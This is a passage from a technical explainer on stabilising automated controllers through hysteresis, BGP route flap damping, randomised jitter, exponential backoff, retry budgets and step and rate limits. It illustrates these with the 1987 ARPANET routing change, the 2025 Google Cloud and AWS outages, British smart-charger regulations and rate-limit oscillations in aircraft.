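Hysteresis can supply the average wait without a timer. Hespanha and Morse analyse a supervisor that scores each candidate controller by its recent errors and switches only when the current controller's score is at least 1 + h times the lowest score. If there are m candidates and old errors fade from the scores at rate 2λ, the average wait is at least ln(1 + h)/(2λm). For two candidates, a fade rate of 0.1 per minute and a rule that the current controller's score must be at least twice its rival's, the average wait is at least about 3.5 minutes, which is just enough for the example above.

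### Route flap damping

The internet joins tens of thousands of separately run networks, whose routers exchange routes through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). A router announces to its neighbours each block of addresses, or prefix, that it can reach, and withdraws the announcement if the route fails. The neighbours revise their own routes and pass the change on. In the early 1990s, a single line that kept failing and recovering, or flapping, could make every core router repeat this work with each change. According to RIPE, a forum for network operators, the load could crash routers and cause further instability.

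BGP has a simple cooldown. By default, a router waits 30 seconds after announcing a route before it announces a change to that route. This merges changes that come in quick succession, but it does little about a line that fails every few minutes. Engineers designed route flap damping for that problem, making the wait depend on how often a route has changed recently. *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) explains how it works and lists the default settings of two large manufacturers, Cisco and Juniper.

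A router keeps a penalty score for each prefix it learns from each neighbour. A withdrawal adds 1,000 points, and a change of path adds 500. A new announcement after a withdrawal adds 1,000 on Juniper routers and nothing on Cisco routers. The score halves every 15 minutes. When it rises above the suppress threshold, which is 2,000 for Cisco and 3,000 for Juniper, the router stops using the route. It starts using the route again when the score has fallen to 750. Further changes during suppression add points and lengthen the suppression, up to a maximum of 60 minutes in total.

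A score of P takes 15 × log₂(P/750) minutes to fall to the reuse level of 750. A score of 3,000 falls to 1,500 after 15 minutes and to 750 after 30. A score of 2,000 takes about 21 minutes to reach the reuse level, and a score of 12,000 takes an hour. The gap between the two thresholds is a form of hysteresis.

The score also works much like the average limit in the theorem, because it allows a short burst of changes but not a high rate. If each change adds 1,000 points and a change arrives every t minutes, the score peaks at 1,000/(1 − 2^(−t/15)). This peak exceeds 3,000 when t is less than about 8.8 minutes.

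### How one failure looked like many

The score counts changes regardless of cause, and in BGP a single failure can produce many changes. When a network withdraws a route, its neighbours still hold older routes to the same destination through each other. In a process operators call path hunting, the neighbours try these routes in turn, announcing longer and longer paths until none is left.

Mao and colleagues trace the process through five networks that all connect to one another. When one withdraws its route, a sixth network, connected to just one of the others, receives three new paths and then a withdrawal. These updates add 3 × 500 + 1,000 = 2,500 penalty points, less a little decay, which is enough to trigger suppression at Cisco's default threshold. The sixth network ignores the route for about 26 minutes after the last change, even if the original fault lasted only a few minutes.

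In the team's simulations, the failed network came back after 500 seconds. In fully connected groups of five or more, this single failure triggered damping, and in the largest groups some outside networks took about an hour to regain the route, compared with under 30 seconds without damping. The team also simulated a fragment of the real internet, where damping set in during 11 of 50 runs. Across all 50 runs, recovery took an average of 243 seconds with damping enabled and 1.7 seconds without it. Since the other 39 runs recovered almost at once, the 11 affected runs must have averaged about 18 minutes.

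Well-connected sites were affected most because they offered more alternative paths to try, and each one added to the score. RIPE reports a case in which one withdrawal produced 41 routing events a few networks away. But more paths did not always lead to more suppression. Mao and colleagues tested an artificial layout in which a single hub connected to every member of a chain. Suppression almost disappeared once there were more than 12 networks, because the order in which messages arrived usually cut the hunt short.

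The simulations also showed that two cooldowns can interfere with each other. In the real fragment, cutting the wait between announcements from 30 seconds to 5 raised the average recovery time from 243 to 558 seconds, because routers announced more of the intermediate paths and the scores rose further. An owner who shortens one wait should check whether anything else in the system counts the extra actions.

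### Raising the threshold

Mao and colleagues proposed a more selective form of damping. Routers would attach a preference to each route they announced, and their neighbours would ignore a run of changes in the same direction, which is the pattern path hunting produces. In simulations, recovery was about as fast as without damping, and routers still suppressed routes that really flapped, though this took up to eight extra messages. But the scheme needed new software on both sides of a connection. According to RIPE, by 2006 network operators had shown no desire for it and manufacturers had not acted on it. That year, RIPE advised operators not to use damping at all.

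The eventual fix was to raise one number, the threshold, which any operator could do alone. Measurements in 2010 had found that 3% of prefixes caused 36% of updates, so a much higher threshold could still catch the prefixes that caused the most updates. The last two columns below show what RIPE published in 2013. The second and third are calculated from the decay formula, with each change adding 1,000 penalty points.

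| Suppress threshold | Steady changes trigger it if closer together than | Wait from threshold to reuse | Cut in update traffic | Prefixes suppressed at some point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 15 min | 21 min | 47% | 14% |
| 4,000 | 6.2 min | 36 min | 26% | 4.2% |
| 6,000 | 3.9 min | 45 min | 19% | 2.1% |
| 12,000 | 1.9 min | 60 min | 11% | 0.63% |

Raising the suppress threshold from 2,000 to 6,000 loses more than half of the traffic reduction, but it avoids suppressing about six in seven of the prefixes that the old setting suppressed. The routes it still suppresses stay out longer because the reuse threshold is unchanged.

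In the internet standard *Making Route Flap Damping Usable*, Pelsser, Bush and colleagues (2014) recommend a suppress threshold of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. They find that these settings generally do not interfere with normal convergence. An operator who chooses 12,000 would probably also have to lengthen the 60-minute maximum suppression time, because with a 15-minute half-life that maximum prevents a route's penalty score from rising above 12,000.

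Manufacturers are to keep their old defaults under the standard, so that networks relying on them aren't disrupted. The standard therefore helps only operators who change the setting themselves. *BGP Beacons, Network Tomography, and Bayesian Computation to Locate Route Flap Damping* (Gray, Mosig and colleagues, 2020) reports the first measurement of how many had done so. The team announced and withdrew test prefixes from seven sites around the world at intervals of 1 to 15 minutes, then searched public routing records for announcements that stopped partway through a burst and reappeared well after it ended.

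In the 2020 study, at least 9% of the networks measured used damping, and about 60% of those kept the manufacturers' defaults, or 5% to 6% of all networks measured. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses networks that damp only their own customers and those hidden behind another network that damps. According to Mosig's *Route Flap Damping in the Wild?!*, some operators keep the defaults because they do not expect manufacturers to ship harmful ones. A March 2026 post signed randy (2026) on a North American network operators' mailing list put the share of networks damping with the old settings at about 9%. The post cites the 2020 study rather than a new count, and it appears to treat every network that damps as using the defaults.

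The old default thresholds are no safer than before. In *Revisiting Recommended BGP Route Flap Damping Configurations*, Mosig, Bush and colleagues applied the damping rules to a week of routing data from 25 networks in June 2020. At the default thresholds, at least one of these networks would have suppressed up to 29% of IPv4 prefixes and 37% of IPv6 prefixes. Although routing updates had increased about tenfold in ten years, the recommended thresholds of 6,000 to 12,000 still worked, and the team favours at least 10,000.

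### What a wait costs

A cooldown delays the controller's response to new, real changes as well as to echoes of its own actions. A change that occurs at a random point in a ten-minute wait goes unanswered for five minutes on average. If real changes arrive at random about once an hour, the chance of at least one occurring during a ten-minute wait is 15%, rising to 39% for a 30-minute wait. A rival who knows the length of the wait can also time their moves to fall within it.

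A cooldown also adds delay to the control loop. Each action stays in force until the controller may act again, so with a ten-minute cooldown the output is five minutes out of date on average. If the rest of the loop adds another five minutes, the controller's response to a swing that repeats every 20 minutes lags by half a cycle and reinforces the swing.

Some disturbances need immediate correction. One that grows by 10% a minute is 2.6 times as large after ten minutes, and a correction that would have been large enough at the start may then be too small. In nonlinear systems, according to Hespanha and Morse, a fixed dwell time can keep a bad controller in place while the system's state goes to infinity. The wait must therefore be shorter than the time an uncorrected disturbance takes to do damage. If that time is shorter than the time an action takes to show its effect, a cooldown is the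 wrong tool.

Alternatively, the controller can keep a record of actions that have not yet taken effect and subtract their expected effects from the error it reads. If the pool is two doses short and one dose is still mixing, the controller adds one more immediately. It can then respond to a second change without repeating its response to the first, but it needs a good estimate of what each action will do. A cap on the number of pending actions limits the harm if the estimate is wrong.

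### Waiting longer in one direction

Acting late is often much more dangerous in one direction than in the other, so each direction can have its own cooldown. For example, a reactor that produces its own heat must be able to start cooling at once but can safely wait before heating again. Autoscalers often wait much longer before removing servers than before adding them.

BGP's 30-second wait once followed the same pattern. In 2002, the standard applied it to announcements but not to withdrawals, so news of a failure travelled faster than news of a new path. Some routers already delayed both, and a 2006 revision of the standard extended the wait to withdrawals. In Mao and colleagues' simulation of the real fragment, delaying both raised the average recovery time from 243 to 410 seconds, because routers kept trying paths that no longer existed. Delaying both made almost no difference in a six-network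 version of the hub layout.

Owners should also distinguish between repeating an action and reversing it. All ten chlorine doses were in the same direction, so a cooldown on reversals alone would have prevented none of them. A controller that over-corrects because its readings are delayed needs a wait before it repeats an action, while one running equipment that wears out from switching back and forth needs a wait before it reverses an action.

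Unequal waits can also make the output drift. If measurement noise keeps crossing both thresholds, a controller that can raise its output every minute but lower it only every ten minutes could make ten increases for each decrease. Over a day, this could move the output far from its starting point without any real change in conditions. The gap between the thresholds must therefore be wide enough that noise rarely triggers the faster action. A limit on the output in that direction also bounds the drift if the owner has underestimated the noise.

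## Randomising when controllers act

A cooldown spaces out one controller's actions, but a thousand controllers that start the same ten-minute wait together will also finish it together. Jitter spreads them out by giving each controller its own random delay. How much jitter each controller needs depends on what synchronised them.

### How independent controllers fall into step

The simplest cause of synchronisation is a shared clock. *The Synchronization of Periodic Routing Messages* (Floyd and Jacobson, 1994) mentions a computer network whose traffic peaked every half-hour, and users who all fetched the latest weather map from Colorado every hour on the hour.

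A shared trigger has the same effect. In an early version of Sprite, an operating system for networked computers, each machine checked with a file server every 30 seconds. When the server came back after a failure, many machines began recovery at once. Their timeouts then also expired together, which delayed the recovery substantially. A price drop can also be a shared trigger, as can a disconnection threshold common to thousands of devices.

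Weak coupling is harder to notice because the controllers start out of step and gradually synchronise. In 1988, the routers on a network at the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory each sent a routing message every 120 seconds. Within hours of a restart, they were all sending at the same time.

Floyd and Jacobson show how routers can become synchronised if each restarts its timer only after sending its own message and processing any others that arrive in the meantime. Suppose router B's timer runs out while router A is still preparing a message. Each router now has two messages to deal with, so they finish and restart their timers at the same time.

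The group then grows because its cycle is longer than a lone router's. Each router in a group of five, for example, has to process five messages before it restarts its timer. The group drifts a little later every round until it meets another router, which joins it, and larger groups drift faster. Floyd and Jacobson simulated 20 routers with timers of about 121 seconds, a processing time of 0.11 seconds per message and random variation of 0.1 seconds either way. In one run, all 20 synchronised in about a day. In another run with the same settings, small groups formed and broke up.

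### How much randomness breaks up a group

A router can leave a group only if its timer runs out early enough for it to finish its own message before the next router's message arrives. Suppose there are i routers in the group, each message takes c seconds to process, and each timer varies by up to R seconds either way. The chance that the earliest router gets away in a given round is

(1 − c/2R)ⁱ

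If R equals the processing time, the chance that a group of 20 loses one member in a given round is about one in a million. At two minutes a round, that would take about four years. If R is ten times the processing time, the chance is 36% a round.

Floyd and Jacobson found that a variation of at least ten times the processing time breaks up groups quickly over a wide range of conditions. As a simpler rule, they recommend drawing each wait at random between 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal period, which should prevent synchronisation whatever the processing time. A 120-second timer would then run for 60 to 180 seconds, with the same average as before.

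Adding one router can abruptly tip a network from disorder into lockstep. In the team's mathematical model, this happened at 9 routers when timers varied by 0.11 seconds either way, and at 22 when they varied by 0.30 seconds. The model is too rough to predict the exact number for a real network, but it shows why a trial with a few controllers may miss the problem.

Each router must draw a new random delay every cycle. A single random delay at start-up would not help, because a growing group absorbs other routers whatever their starting times. Another remedy is to restart each timer as soon as it runs out, before any processing. This removes the coupling, but routers that happen to start together would stay together.

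The 30-second wait between BGP route announcements also has jitter. Under an older version of the standard, reproduced in *9.2.3.3 Jitter* in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia, routers multiply the wait by a random factor between 0.75 and 1, so it lasts from 22.5 to 30 seconds. The wait therefore varies by 3.75 seconds either side of its midpoint, which satisfies the ten-times rule if processing takes less than about 0.4 seconds.

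### Sizing the window

When a shared clock or trigger makes controllers act together, the maximum random delay depends on what the shared system can absorb. If a million car chargers, each drawing 7 kilowatts, all start when a cheap electricity rate begins, they add 7,000 megawatts at once. If each waits a random time of up to 600 seconds, they add 7,000/600 = 11.7 megawatts a second, and the average wait is five minutes. A maximum delay of 1,800 seconds lowers the rise to 3.9 megawatts a second but makes the average wait 15 minutes.

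An owner can find the window by dividing the total load by the fastest rise the system can follow. If the grid could follow only 5 megawatts a second, the million chargers would need a window of 1,400 seconds.

Smaller groups need a margin because random arrivals bunch together. Suppose 10,000 programs must reconnect to a database that can accept 200 connections a second. Spreading them randomly over 50 seconds gives an average of 200 a second, but the database would then receive more than 200 in nearly half of those seconds. The number arriving in a second has a standard deviation of about the square root of its average. An average of 162 is three standard deviations below the limit and requires a window of 62 seconds. The chargers need almost no margin, since about 1,667 of them start each second and chance typically changes that by only 2.5%.

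Some controllers, such as dispatchers that share load figures, must act one at a time, with a refresh between moves. By the same formula used for breaking up a group of routers, the chance that the earliest of n dispatchers acts alone is (1 − d/W)ⁿ, where d is the refresh time and W is the window. With a ten-second refresh, three dispatchers need a window of almost five minutes for a 90% chance, and ten need almost 16 minutes. For a large group, it is quicker to let one dispatcher act for all of them or to make each one's steps smaller.

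Jitter also works best when nobody gains by going first. Otherwise, a sender can send several copies of a message and benefit from whichever has the shortest delay.

### The British rule for car chargers

British law requires jitter in electric vehicle chargers. The UK government's *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021) requires a charger, by default, to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate, with a new delay drawn each time to the nearest second. The charger must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds, and the maximum must be remotely adjustable. The rule has applied since 30 June 2022 to chargers sold in Great Britain for homes and workplaces, according to the UK government's *Regulations*, a guide for sellers. It does not cover public or rapid chargers.

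The official reason is grid stability. In an impact assessment with the same title as the regulations, the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (2021) warned that large numbers of chargers might start or stop at once, for example when the price drops, and make the grid hard to balance. The regulations could themselves synchronise charging, because they require chargers to come with default charging hours outside the daily peaks. If many manufacturers set those hours to start when the evening peak ends, their customers' cars would all begin charging then.

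The delay does not apply when the owner or driver overrides it, or when the charger is providing a service that adjusts demand in response to the grid's needs, which a random wait could undermine. Nor does it apply if something else has already added an equivalent random delay. Without this last exemption, an energy supplier's software and the charger could each add up to 600 seconds. The average wait would double to ten minutes, but the load would still rise by 11.7 megawatts a second at its fastest.

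The delay's main weakness is that users can override it. In a December 2025 consultation, *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025), the government reported that some in the industry had read the rule as letting users switch the delay off permanently. If a tenth of the million chargers had no delay, they would add 700 megawatts of demand at once, as much as the whole million would add in a minute with the delay.

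The UK government's draft replacement, *The Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, would let users cancel the delay for only one use at a time. It keeps the limits of 10 and 30 minutes and would extend them to home batteries and many electric heating appliances from 31 December 2027. The draft drops the exemption for a delay already applied elsewhere, although the consultation describes the 10 minutes as an aggregate. The consultation closed on 5 February 2026, and the government planned to lay the regulations before Parliament in the first half of that year.

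The consultation also addresses power cuts, since the return of supply triggers every appliance in the area at the same time. It proposes that appliances resume their load after a random delay unless someone switches them on by hand. This would start as voluntary guidance, and the government intends to make it a legal requirement from 2029.

### Retries and exponential backoff

Programs usually retry when a request gets no answer, so a shared failure makes them retry together. A program using exponential backoff doubles its wait after each failure, for example from 1 second to 2, 4 and 8, up to some maximum. Doubling helps because a program can't tell how many others are waiting. If many are, more attempts fail and the waits lengthen until the service can handle the requests.

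Without jitter, programs rejected at the same time also retry at the same time. Suppose 1,000 programs contact a service at once, the service can accept 100 of them each second, and each program doubles its wait after every rejection. The service accepts 100 and rejects 900, which all return one second later. It accepts another 100, and the other 800 return two seconds after that. The last 100 get through on their tenth attempt, 511 seconds after the start, although the service has been idle for all but ten of those seconds.

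With jitter, each program waits a random time between zero and its current maximum. The 900 rejected programs spread their retries over one second, and 100 get through. The remaining 800 spread theirs over two seconds and 200 get through, then 600 retry over four seconds and 400 get through. The last 200 retry over eight seconds and all succeed. If each round ends before the next begins, every program has connected within about 15 seconds.

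Designers must also choose a maximum wait. If 10,000 programs keep failing to connect and each waits a random time of up to C seconds between attempts, they make about 20,000/C attempts a second. A service that can handle 200 attempts a second therefore needs a maximum wait of at least 100 seconds. With that maximum, the average program will stay disconnected for up to 50 seconds after the service recovers from a long failure, which may tempt some users to disable backoff.

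### The Google Cloud outage of June 2025

Google's incident report, reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), describes what happened to a system without this protection. On 12 June 2025, a policy change with blank fields spread to databases in every region within seconds. It crashed Service Control, the program that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within its quota.

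Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes, and within 40 they had finished rolling out a switch that disabled the faulty code. Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger ones, including us-central1, the many restarting copies of Service Control overloaded the database they depended on. Google says Service Control lacked randomised exponential backoff.

Full recovery in us-central1 took up to about 2 hours 40 minutes. Even if that figure runs from the first crash, about two hours of it came after the rollout of the switch. To end the overload, the engineers limited how fast new copies could start and sent some traffic to other databases. Google promised to check that its systems use randomised exponential backoff and to spread global data changes gradually, which would remove the shared trigger that crashed every region at once.

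### When spreading the load is not enough

Jitter changes when load arrives but does not reduce it. After ten minutes, the million chargers still draw 7,000 megawatts. Suppose 20 of them share a street transformer that can supply only 14 at a time, and each car needs three hours to charge. Even if the starts were equally spaced, they would have to spread over more than four hours to avoid an overload. A ten-minute window would only postpone the overload, so the street would need a limit on the total load.

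Retries can be worse, because failures create more load, which causes more failures. Suppose a service can process 1,000 requests a second, in order of arrival, and users send 800. Their programs abandon each attempt after one second and retry up to three times. A brief fault leaves 6,000 requests in the queue, so the wait is six seconds and every answer arrives after the program has stopped waiting. Each request therefore leads to four attempts, so the service receives 3,200 attempts a second. The queue keeps growing after the fault ends, even though users' demand has never exceeded the service's capacity.

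In 2021, Nathan Bronson and colleagues called this kind of collapse a metastable failure, in which a temporary trigger overloads a system and a feedback loop then keeps it overloaded. In 2022, Lexiang Huang and colleagues traced at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade to such failures.

Backoff with jitter would not end the overload in this example. If each retry waited 30 seconds, the load would dip temporarily, but the service would soon receive 800 new requests and 2,400 delayed retries every second. Backoff reduces the load when a fixed number of programs each wait for an answer before sending anything else, but it only delays the retries when new users keep arriving and every request still gets four attempts.

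A retry budget limits retries to a share of ordinary requests. A program can keep the budget as a counter that gains 0.1 for each new request and loses 1 for each retry. When the counter is below 1, the program reports a failure instead of retrying. The counter needs a ceiling, or a long period with few retries would build up enough credit for a burst of them.

With a 10% budget, the service in the example would receive at most 880 attempts a second once any saved credit had run out. The queue would shrink by 120 a second, and the wait would drop below one second after about 42 seconds. For the queue to shrink, new requests plus retries must stay below capacity, which sets the largest safe budget:

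| Normal load as a share of capacity | Retry budget must be below |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 25% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 95% | 5% |

A fixed number of retries per request gives much less protection. If every program may retry once, the service can recover by itself only if its normal load is below half its capacity, or below a quarter with three retries. Retries also multiply when services call one another. If three services in a chain each make up to four attempts, one user's request can become 4³ = 64 attempts at the far end. With a 10% retry budget at each stage, the average is at most 1.1³ ≈ 1.33 attempts per request.

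When a fault is minor, the budget blocks retries that would have succeeded. If 30% of attempts fail at random and the service has capacity to spare, one retry for every failure raises the success rate from 70% to 91%. A 10% budget raises it only to 77%, because it allows a retry for a third of the failures. An owner can choose a larger budget for a service that normally has plenty of spare capacity, but should base it on the busiest hour.

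A service's owner often doesn't control the programs that call it, and so can't rely on their budgets. The service can protect itself by rejecting requests early when the queue is long and by discarding those whose senders have given up. In the example, a queue limit of 500 requests would keep the wait to half a second, so the service would still do useful work while rejecting others.

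## Limiting how fast and how far a controller may move

A retry budget limits how often a program acts. Step limits and output bounds restrict how far a controller may move, and a rate limit caps how much it may change per second or minute. The simplest restraint is to have a controller correct only part of the error it measures. A short calculation shows how large that part can be.

### How much of the error to correct

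Suppose four download programs share a link that can carry 100 megabits a second. Each runs at 15, which leaves 40 unused. If all four speed up by 40 at once to use the spare capacity, their total demand rises to 220, which is 120 more than the link can carry.

In general, let e be the gap between a controller's output and its target, and let a be the fraction of the gap that the controller closes in each round. The controller moves by ae. If its target falls by s for each unit it moves, the target falls by sae, and the new gap is

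e − ae − sae = e × (1 − a(1 + s))

The gap shrinks each round only if the multiplier, 1 − a(1 + s), lies between −1 and 1, so the fraction a must stay below 2/(1 + s).

In the download example, a program's target is its present speed plus the unused capacity. When every program speeds up by 1, the unused capacity falls by 4, so each target falls by 3. With s = 3, a must stay below 0.5. Undamped programs have a = 1 and multiply the gap by −3 each round, so a gap of 40 becomes −120, then 360. In practice, speeds cannot fall below zero, so the four programs would alternate between leaving the link idle and requesting four times its capacity. With a = 0.25, each program adds 10 and the multiplier is zero, so the link is full after one round.

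With n identical programs, s is n − 1 and the limit on a is 2/n. The designer of one program may have no way to know n. With a = 0.6, a trial with two programs goes well, because the gap shrinks to a fifth of its size each round. With four programs, the multiplier is −1.4 and the swings grow. A smaller fraction tolerates more company but makes a lone program slow:

| Fraction corrected each round | Swings stop dying out at | Rounds for a lone program to close 90% of a gap |
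|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 programs | about 3 |
| 0.25 | 8 programs | about 8 |
| 0.1 | 20 programs | about 22 |
| 0.05 | 40 programs | about 45 |

The formula assumes that each program has the result of one round before it starts the next. If readings are one round old, the limit halves to 1/(1 + s). The four programs with a = 0.25, which filled the link exactly when readings were fresh, would then oscillate for ever.

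A smaller fraction slows a runaway but cannot end it. When the booksellers' programs raised prices, each target rose by more than the price had moved, so s was less than −1. With s in that range, the multiplier exceeds 1 for any positive a.

A step limit works differently because it restrains only large corrections. If each undamped download program may change its speed by at most 3 a round, the gap changes by at most 12 a round. A gap of 40 goes to 28, 16, 4 and −8, then alternates between 4 and −8. In general, a step limit of c leaves a swing up to c(1 + s) wide. An owner can set the step limit by dividing the largest tolerable swing by 1 + s, and can add a smaller fraction or a dead band to remove the remaining swing.

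Step limits and rate limits also have different effects when somebody changes how often a program acts. A program that may move 2 units a round and acts once a minute can move 2 units a minute. If an upgrade makes it act every second, the same step limit allows 120 units a minute. Where the danger depends on speed, as it does with machinery, the owner should state the limit per unit of time.

### The ARPANET routing change of 1987

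From May 1979, each ARPANET router measured the average delay on its links over the previous ten seconds and sent the figures to the other routers. Routers then used the path with the lowest total delay. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) explains why this worked in light traffic and failed in heavy traffic.

In one example, two regions are joined by two equal links, A and B. If most traffic happens to use A, its queues grow and its reported delay rises. Every router then moves its traffic to B, which becomes congested while A empties. After the next delay reports, the routers move it all back. At any moment, half of the capacity between the regions goes unused. The large changes in delay also trigger more routing messages and recalculation, which use up more capacity.

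The swing was so complete partly because the reported cost of a busy 56-kilobit link could be 20 times that of a quiet one. A busy 9.6-kilobit link could have 127 times the reported cost of a quiet 56-kilobit link, so routers could in principle prefer a path of 127 quiet links to a single busy one. There was also no limit on how much a reported cost could change between updates, and all the routers recalculated at almost the same moment.

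Random delays would have been hard to add because each message carried only its destination, so the routers had to agree on the whole route. If some routers had switched to new costs before others, messages could have looped between them. In July 1987, the engineers therefore kept the route calculation and changed only the cost reported for each link.

They made four changes to it. The router first converted the delay into an estimate of how busy the link was, then took the mean of that estimate and the previous running average. Khanna and Zinky credit the averaging with making the swings slower rather than smaller, and the slower swings required fewer routing messages.

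The new routing metric for a 56-kilobit link could range only from 30 to 90. An idle link had a metric of 30, equal to one hop, so even a badly congested link looked at most two hops longer than an idle one. The two-hop limit reflected a judgement about how far traffic should detour in a network of that size. The metric for an ordinary land line stayed constant below 50% use, which amounts to a dead band.

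Each update could change a link's reported cost by only a little more than half a hop, or just over 15 units. A link therefore needed at least four updates, or about 40 seconds, to go from its lowest cost to its highest. This let traffic leave a congested link in stages. Traffic with an almost equally short alternative route moved first, and traffic facing a longer detour moved only if the congestion continued.

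The fourth change set a minimum movement of a little less than half a hop and suppressed anything smaller. Together with the maximum, this meant that a cost either stayed the same or moved by roughly 15 units.

Khanna and Zinky tested the design on a model of the network and its peak-hour traffic in July 1987. An average link lost more than 90% of its traffic if it reported a cost of four hops. A link that was 75% busy reported four hops under the old rule but two under the new one, and at two hops it lost less than 30% of its traffic.

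That response depended on the costs of all the other links and on who was sending to whom, so no router could work out s from its own measurements. It could also be extremely steep, because when two paths had equal costs, a tiny change in one could move all the traffic that could take either path. No practical fraction is small enough to damp such a steep response, so the engineers accepted some swings and limited their size. They also made the largest permitted decrease one unit smaller than the largest increase. Costs that were cycling then rose by one unit each cycle and drifted apart, which broke some of the ties.

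A new or repaired link had a different kind of step limit. It started at its highest cost and drew a little more traffic with each update, so its arrival did not disturb other links.

Between May and August 1987, average round-trip delay in peak hours fell 46%, from 635 to 339 milliseconds, although traffic rose 13%. The number of messages dropped because of congestion also fell sharply. But the new routing rule was not the only difference, since the shortest available paths for the August traffic were 18% shorter. If delay had fallen in proportion to path length, it would have dropped to about 519 milliseconds without the new rule. The further drop from 519 to 339 milliseconds, about 35%, is a more cautious estimate of the rule's effect. The routes traffic actually took also went from 24% to 14% longer than the shortest possible, which gives this estimate some support.

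In exchange, the network no longer guaranteed the lowest-delay path in light traffic, and it could take several updates to move traffic off a truly overloaded link. The new link costs worked best with many small flows, because each router sent all traffic for a given destination along one path. The network could not gradually move a single flow large enough to fill a link.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

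The ARPANET's limits governed where traffic went. Many current systems also let a controller decide how much equipment is in service, and if its output has no limit, it can remove healthy capacity. This happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, on 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* gives the sequence of events in Pacific time.

The disruption began at 11:48 pm the previous evening, when two copies of an automated program that maintains internet addresses interfered with each other and deleted the address of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. Engineers restored the address by 2:25 am, but two controllers elsewhere then prolonged the disruption.

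One AWS system manages the physical servers that host customers' virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server and renews it every few minutes. During a database failure, many leases expired, and a server without one could not accept new virtual machines. When the database returned, the system tried to renew all the leases at once. There were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout queued another attempt, a state AWS calls congestive collapse.

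At 4:14 am, after trying other remedies, engineers throttled the incoming work and restarted some of the manager's host computers, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 am every server had a lease. The leasing failure had continued for about three hours after its cause ended, including an hour and 49 minutes before the throttling began.

A queue limit can prevent such a collapse by keeping the wait shorter than the timeout, as in the earlier example of overloaded retries. AWS plans a limit that depends on queue length for the systems that send network settings to new machines. Those systems also had a backlog that morning, and it led to the failure of the load balancers, which spread customers' requests over many servers. A separate health checker tests each balancer's nodes and the servers behind it, and takes out of service any that fail.

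The health checker began using new machines before their network settings had arrived, so some checks failed even though the equipment being tested was healthy. Results alternated between fail and pass, so the system kept removing equipment and putting it back. These changes overloaded the health checker and delayed its tests. The delays set off an automatic failover, which removed capacity in whole zones (groups of data centres). Customers saw connection errors wherever the remaining capacity was too small for their traffic.

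Engineers detected the problem at 6:52 am. At 9:36 am they switched automatic failover off altogether, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the errors. They switched it on again at 2:09 pm, after new machines were working normally.

Hysteresis could have reduced the alternation, for example by requiring several passed health checks in a row before equipment returned to service. But it would not have limited the damage from a long run of false failures. AWS is adding "velocity control", which limits how much capacity one load balancer may remove when failed health checks cause a zone failover.

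Limiting the total capacity a balancer can remove is more important than limiting how fast it can remove it. A balancer allowed to remove 10% of its original capacity every ten minutes would have nothing left after 100 minutes, but the engineers needed 164 minutes from detecting the problem to switching off failover. A cap on the total would have kept the remaining capacity in service throughout that time.

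An owner can calculate that cap from the normal load. If servers run at load u and can handle at most m, removing a share f raises the load on the rest to u/(1 − f), so f must be no more than 1 − u/m. With servers that can run at up to 90%, automation could safely remove half of them at 45% load, a third at 60% and a sixth at 75%. The cap should be based on the load in the busiest hour, when the fewest servers are spare.

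The cap does harm when the failures are real. Suppose the load is 60% of capacity, the cap allows a third of the servers to be removed, and half of the servers are broken. A quarter of the servers still in use are then broken, so about a quarter of requests fail until somebody intervenes. Without the cap, the healthy half would face a load of 120% and might fail as well. Capping each balancer separately also doesn't prevent simultaneous removals across the region, because a fault in a shared health checker could make every balancer remove its full allowance at once.

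### When a rate limit makes swings worse

A rate limit can also cause an oscillation by adding a delay. When a controller demands a faster change than the limit allows, the output falls behind. When the demand then reverses, the output keeps moving in the old direction until the two meet.

Suppose demand for servers rises and falls by 20 around its average every 20 minutes, and an autoscaler may add or remove 2 servers a minute. At its steepest, demand changes by about 6.3 servers a minute, so the autoscaler can't keep up. The number of servers zigzags between only 10 above and 10 below the average, and keeps rising for 3 minutes and 20 seconds after demand peaks. Engineers express this lag as an angle, with 360° for a full cycle, so here it is 60°.

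Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, gives a formula for the lag. For a smooth swing that keeps the output moving at its limit the whole time,

lag = arccos(π/2 × permitted rate / steepest demanded rate)

The formula applies when the demanded rate is at least about 1.9 times the limit. The lag is 38° at twice the limit and 72° at five times the limit. It never exceeds 90°, but many loops cannot tolerate a lag of 45°.

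Limits on speed can cause dangerous oscillations in aircraft. Hydraulic actuators can move a plane's control surfaces only so fast, and designers often set a lower speed limit in software to protect the hardware. If the surfaces fall behind the pilot's commands, the nose responds late. The pilot then pushes harder, which demands even faster movement and adds more lag, until the corrections reinforce the nose's swings.

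In 1992, this type of oscillation led to the crash of a YF-22, a prototype American fighter, at Edwards Air Force Base. Recordings that Klyde reproduces show the nose moving about half a cycle out of step with the pilot's force on the stick. The pilot, Thomas Morgenfeld, thought something had broken. Rate-limited controls may also have contributed to the crash of a Swedish JAS 39 Gripen the following year.

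The Gripen is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer must constantly correct its flight. Its control system typically has a phase margin of 45°, which is the extra lag it can take before swings stop dying out. By Klyde's formula, a swing that demands 2.2 times the permitted rate uses up the whole margin. This is only a rough guide, because the rate limit also weakens each correction. This may help in a stable loop, but an unstable aircraft needs a minimum amount of correction to stay in the air.

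Tests with small movements will not reveal the problem. If a control surface can move at no more than 20° a second and each full swing takes two seconds, a swing of 5° either way needs at most 16° a second, so the limit has no effect. A swing of 15° either way needs up to 47° a second, and the surface lags the command by 48° of phase. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes the onset of pilot-induced oscillations as "cliff-like" because a plane can fly superbly until they begin. Most of the severe ones on record involved rate-limited controls.

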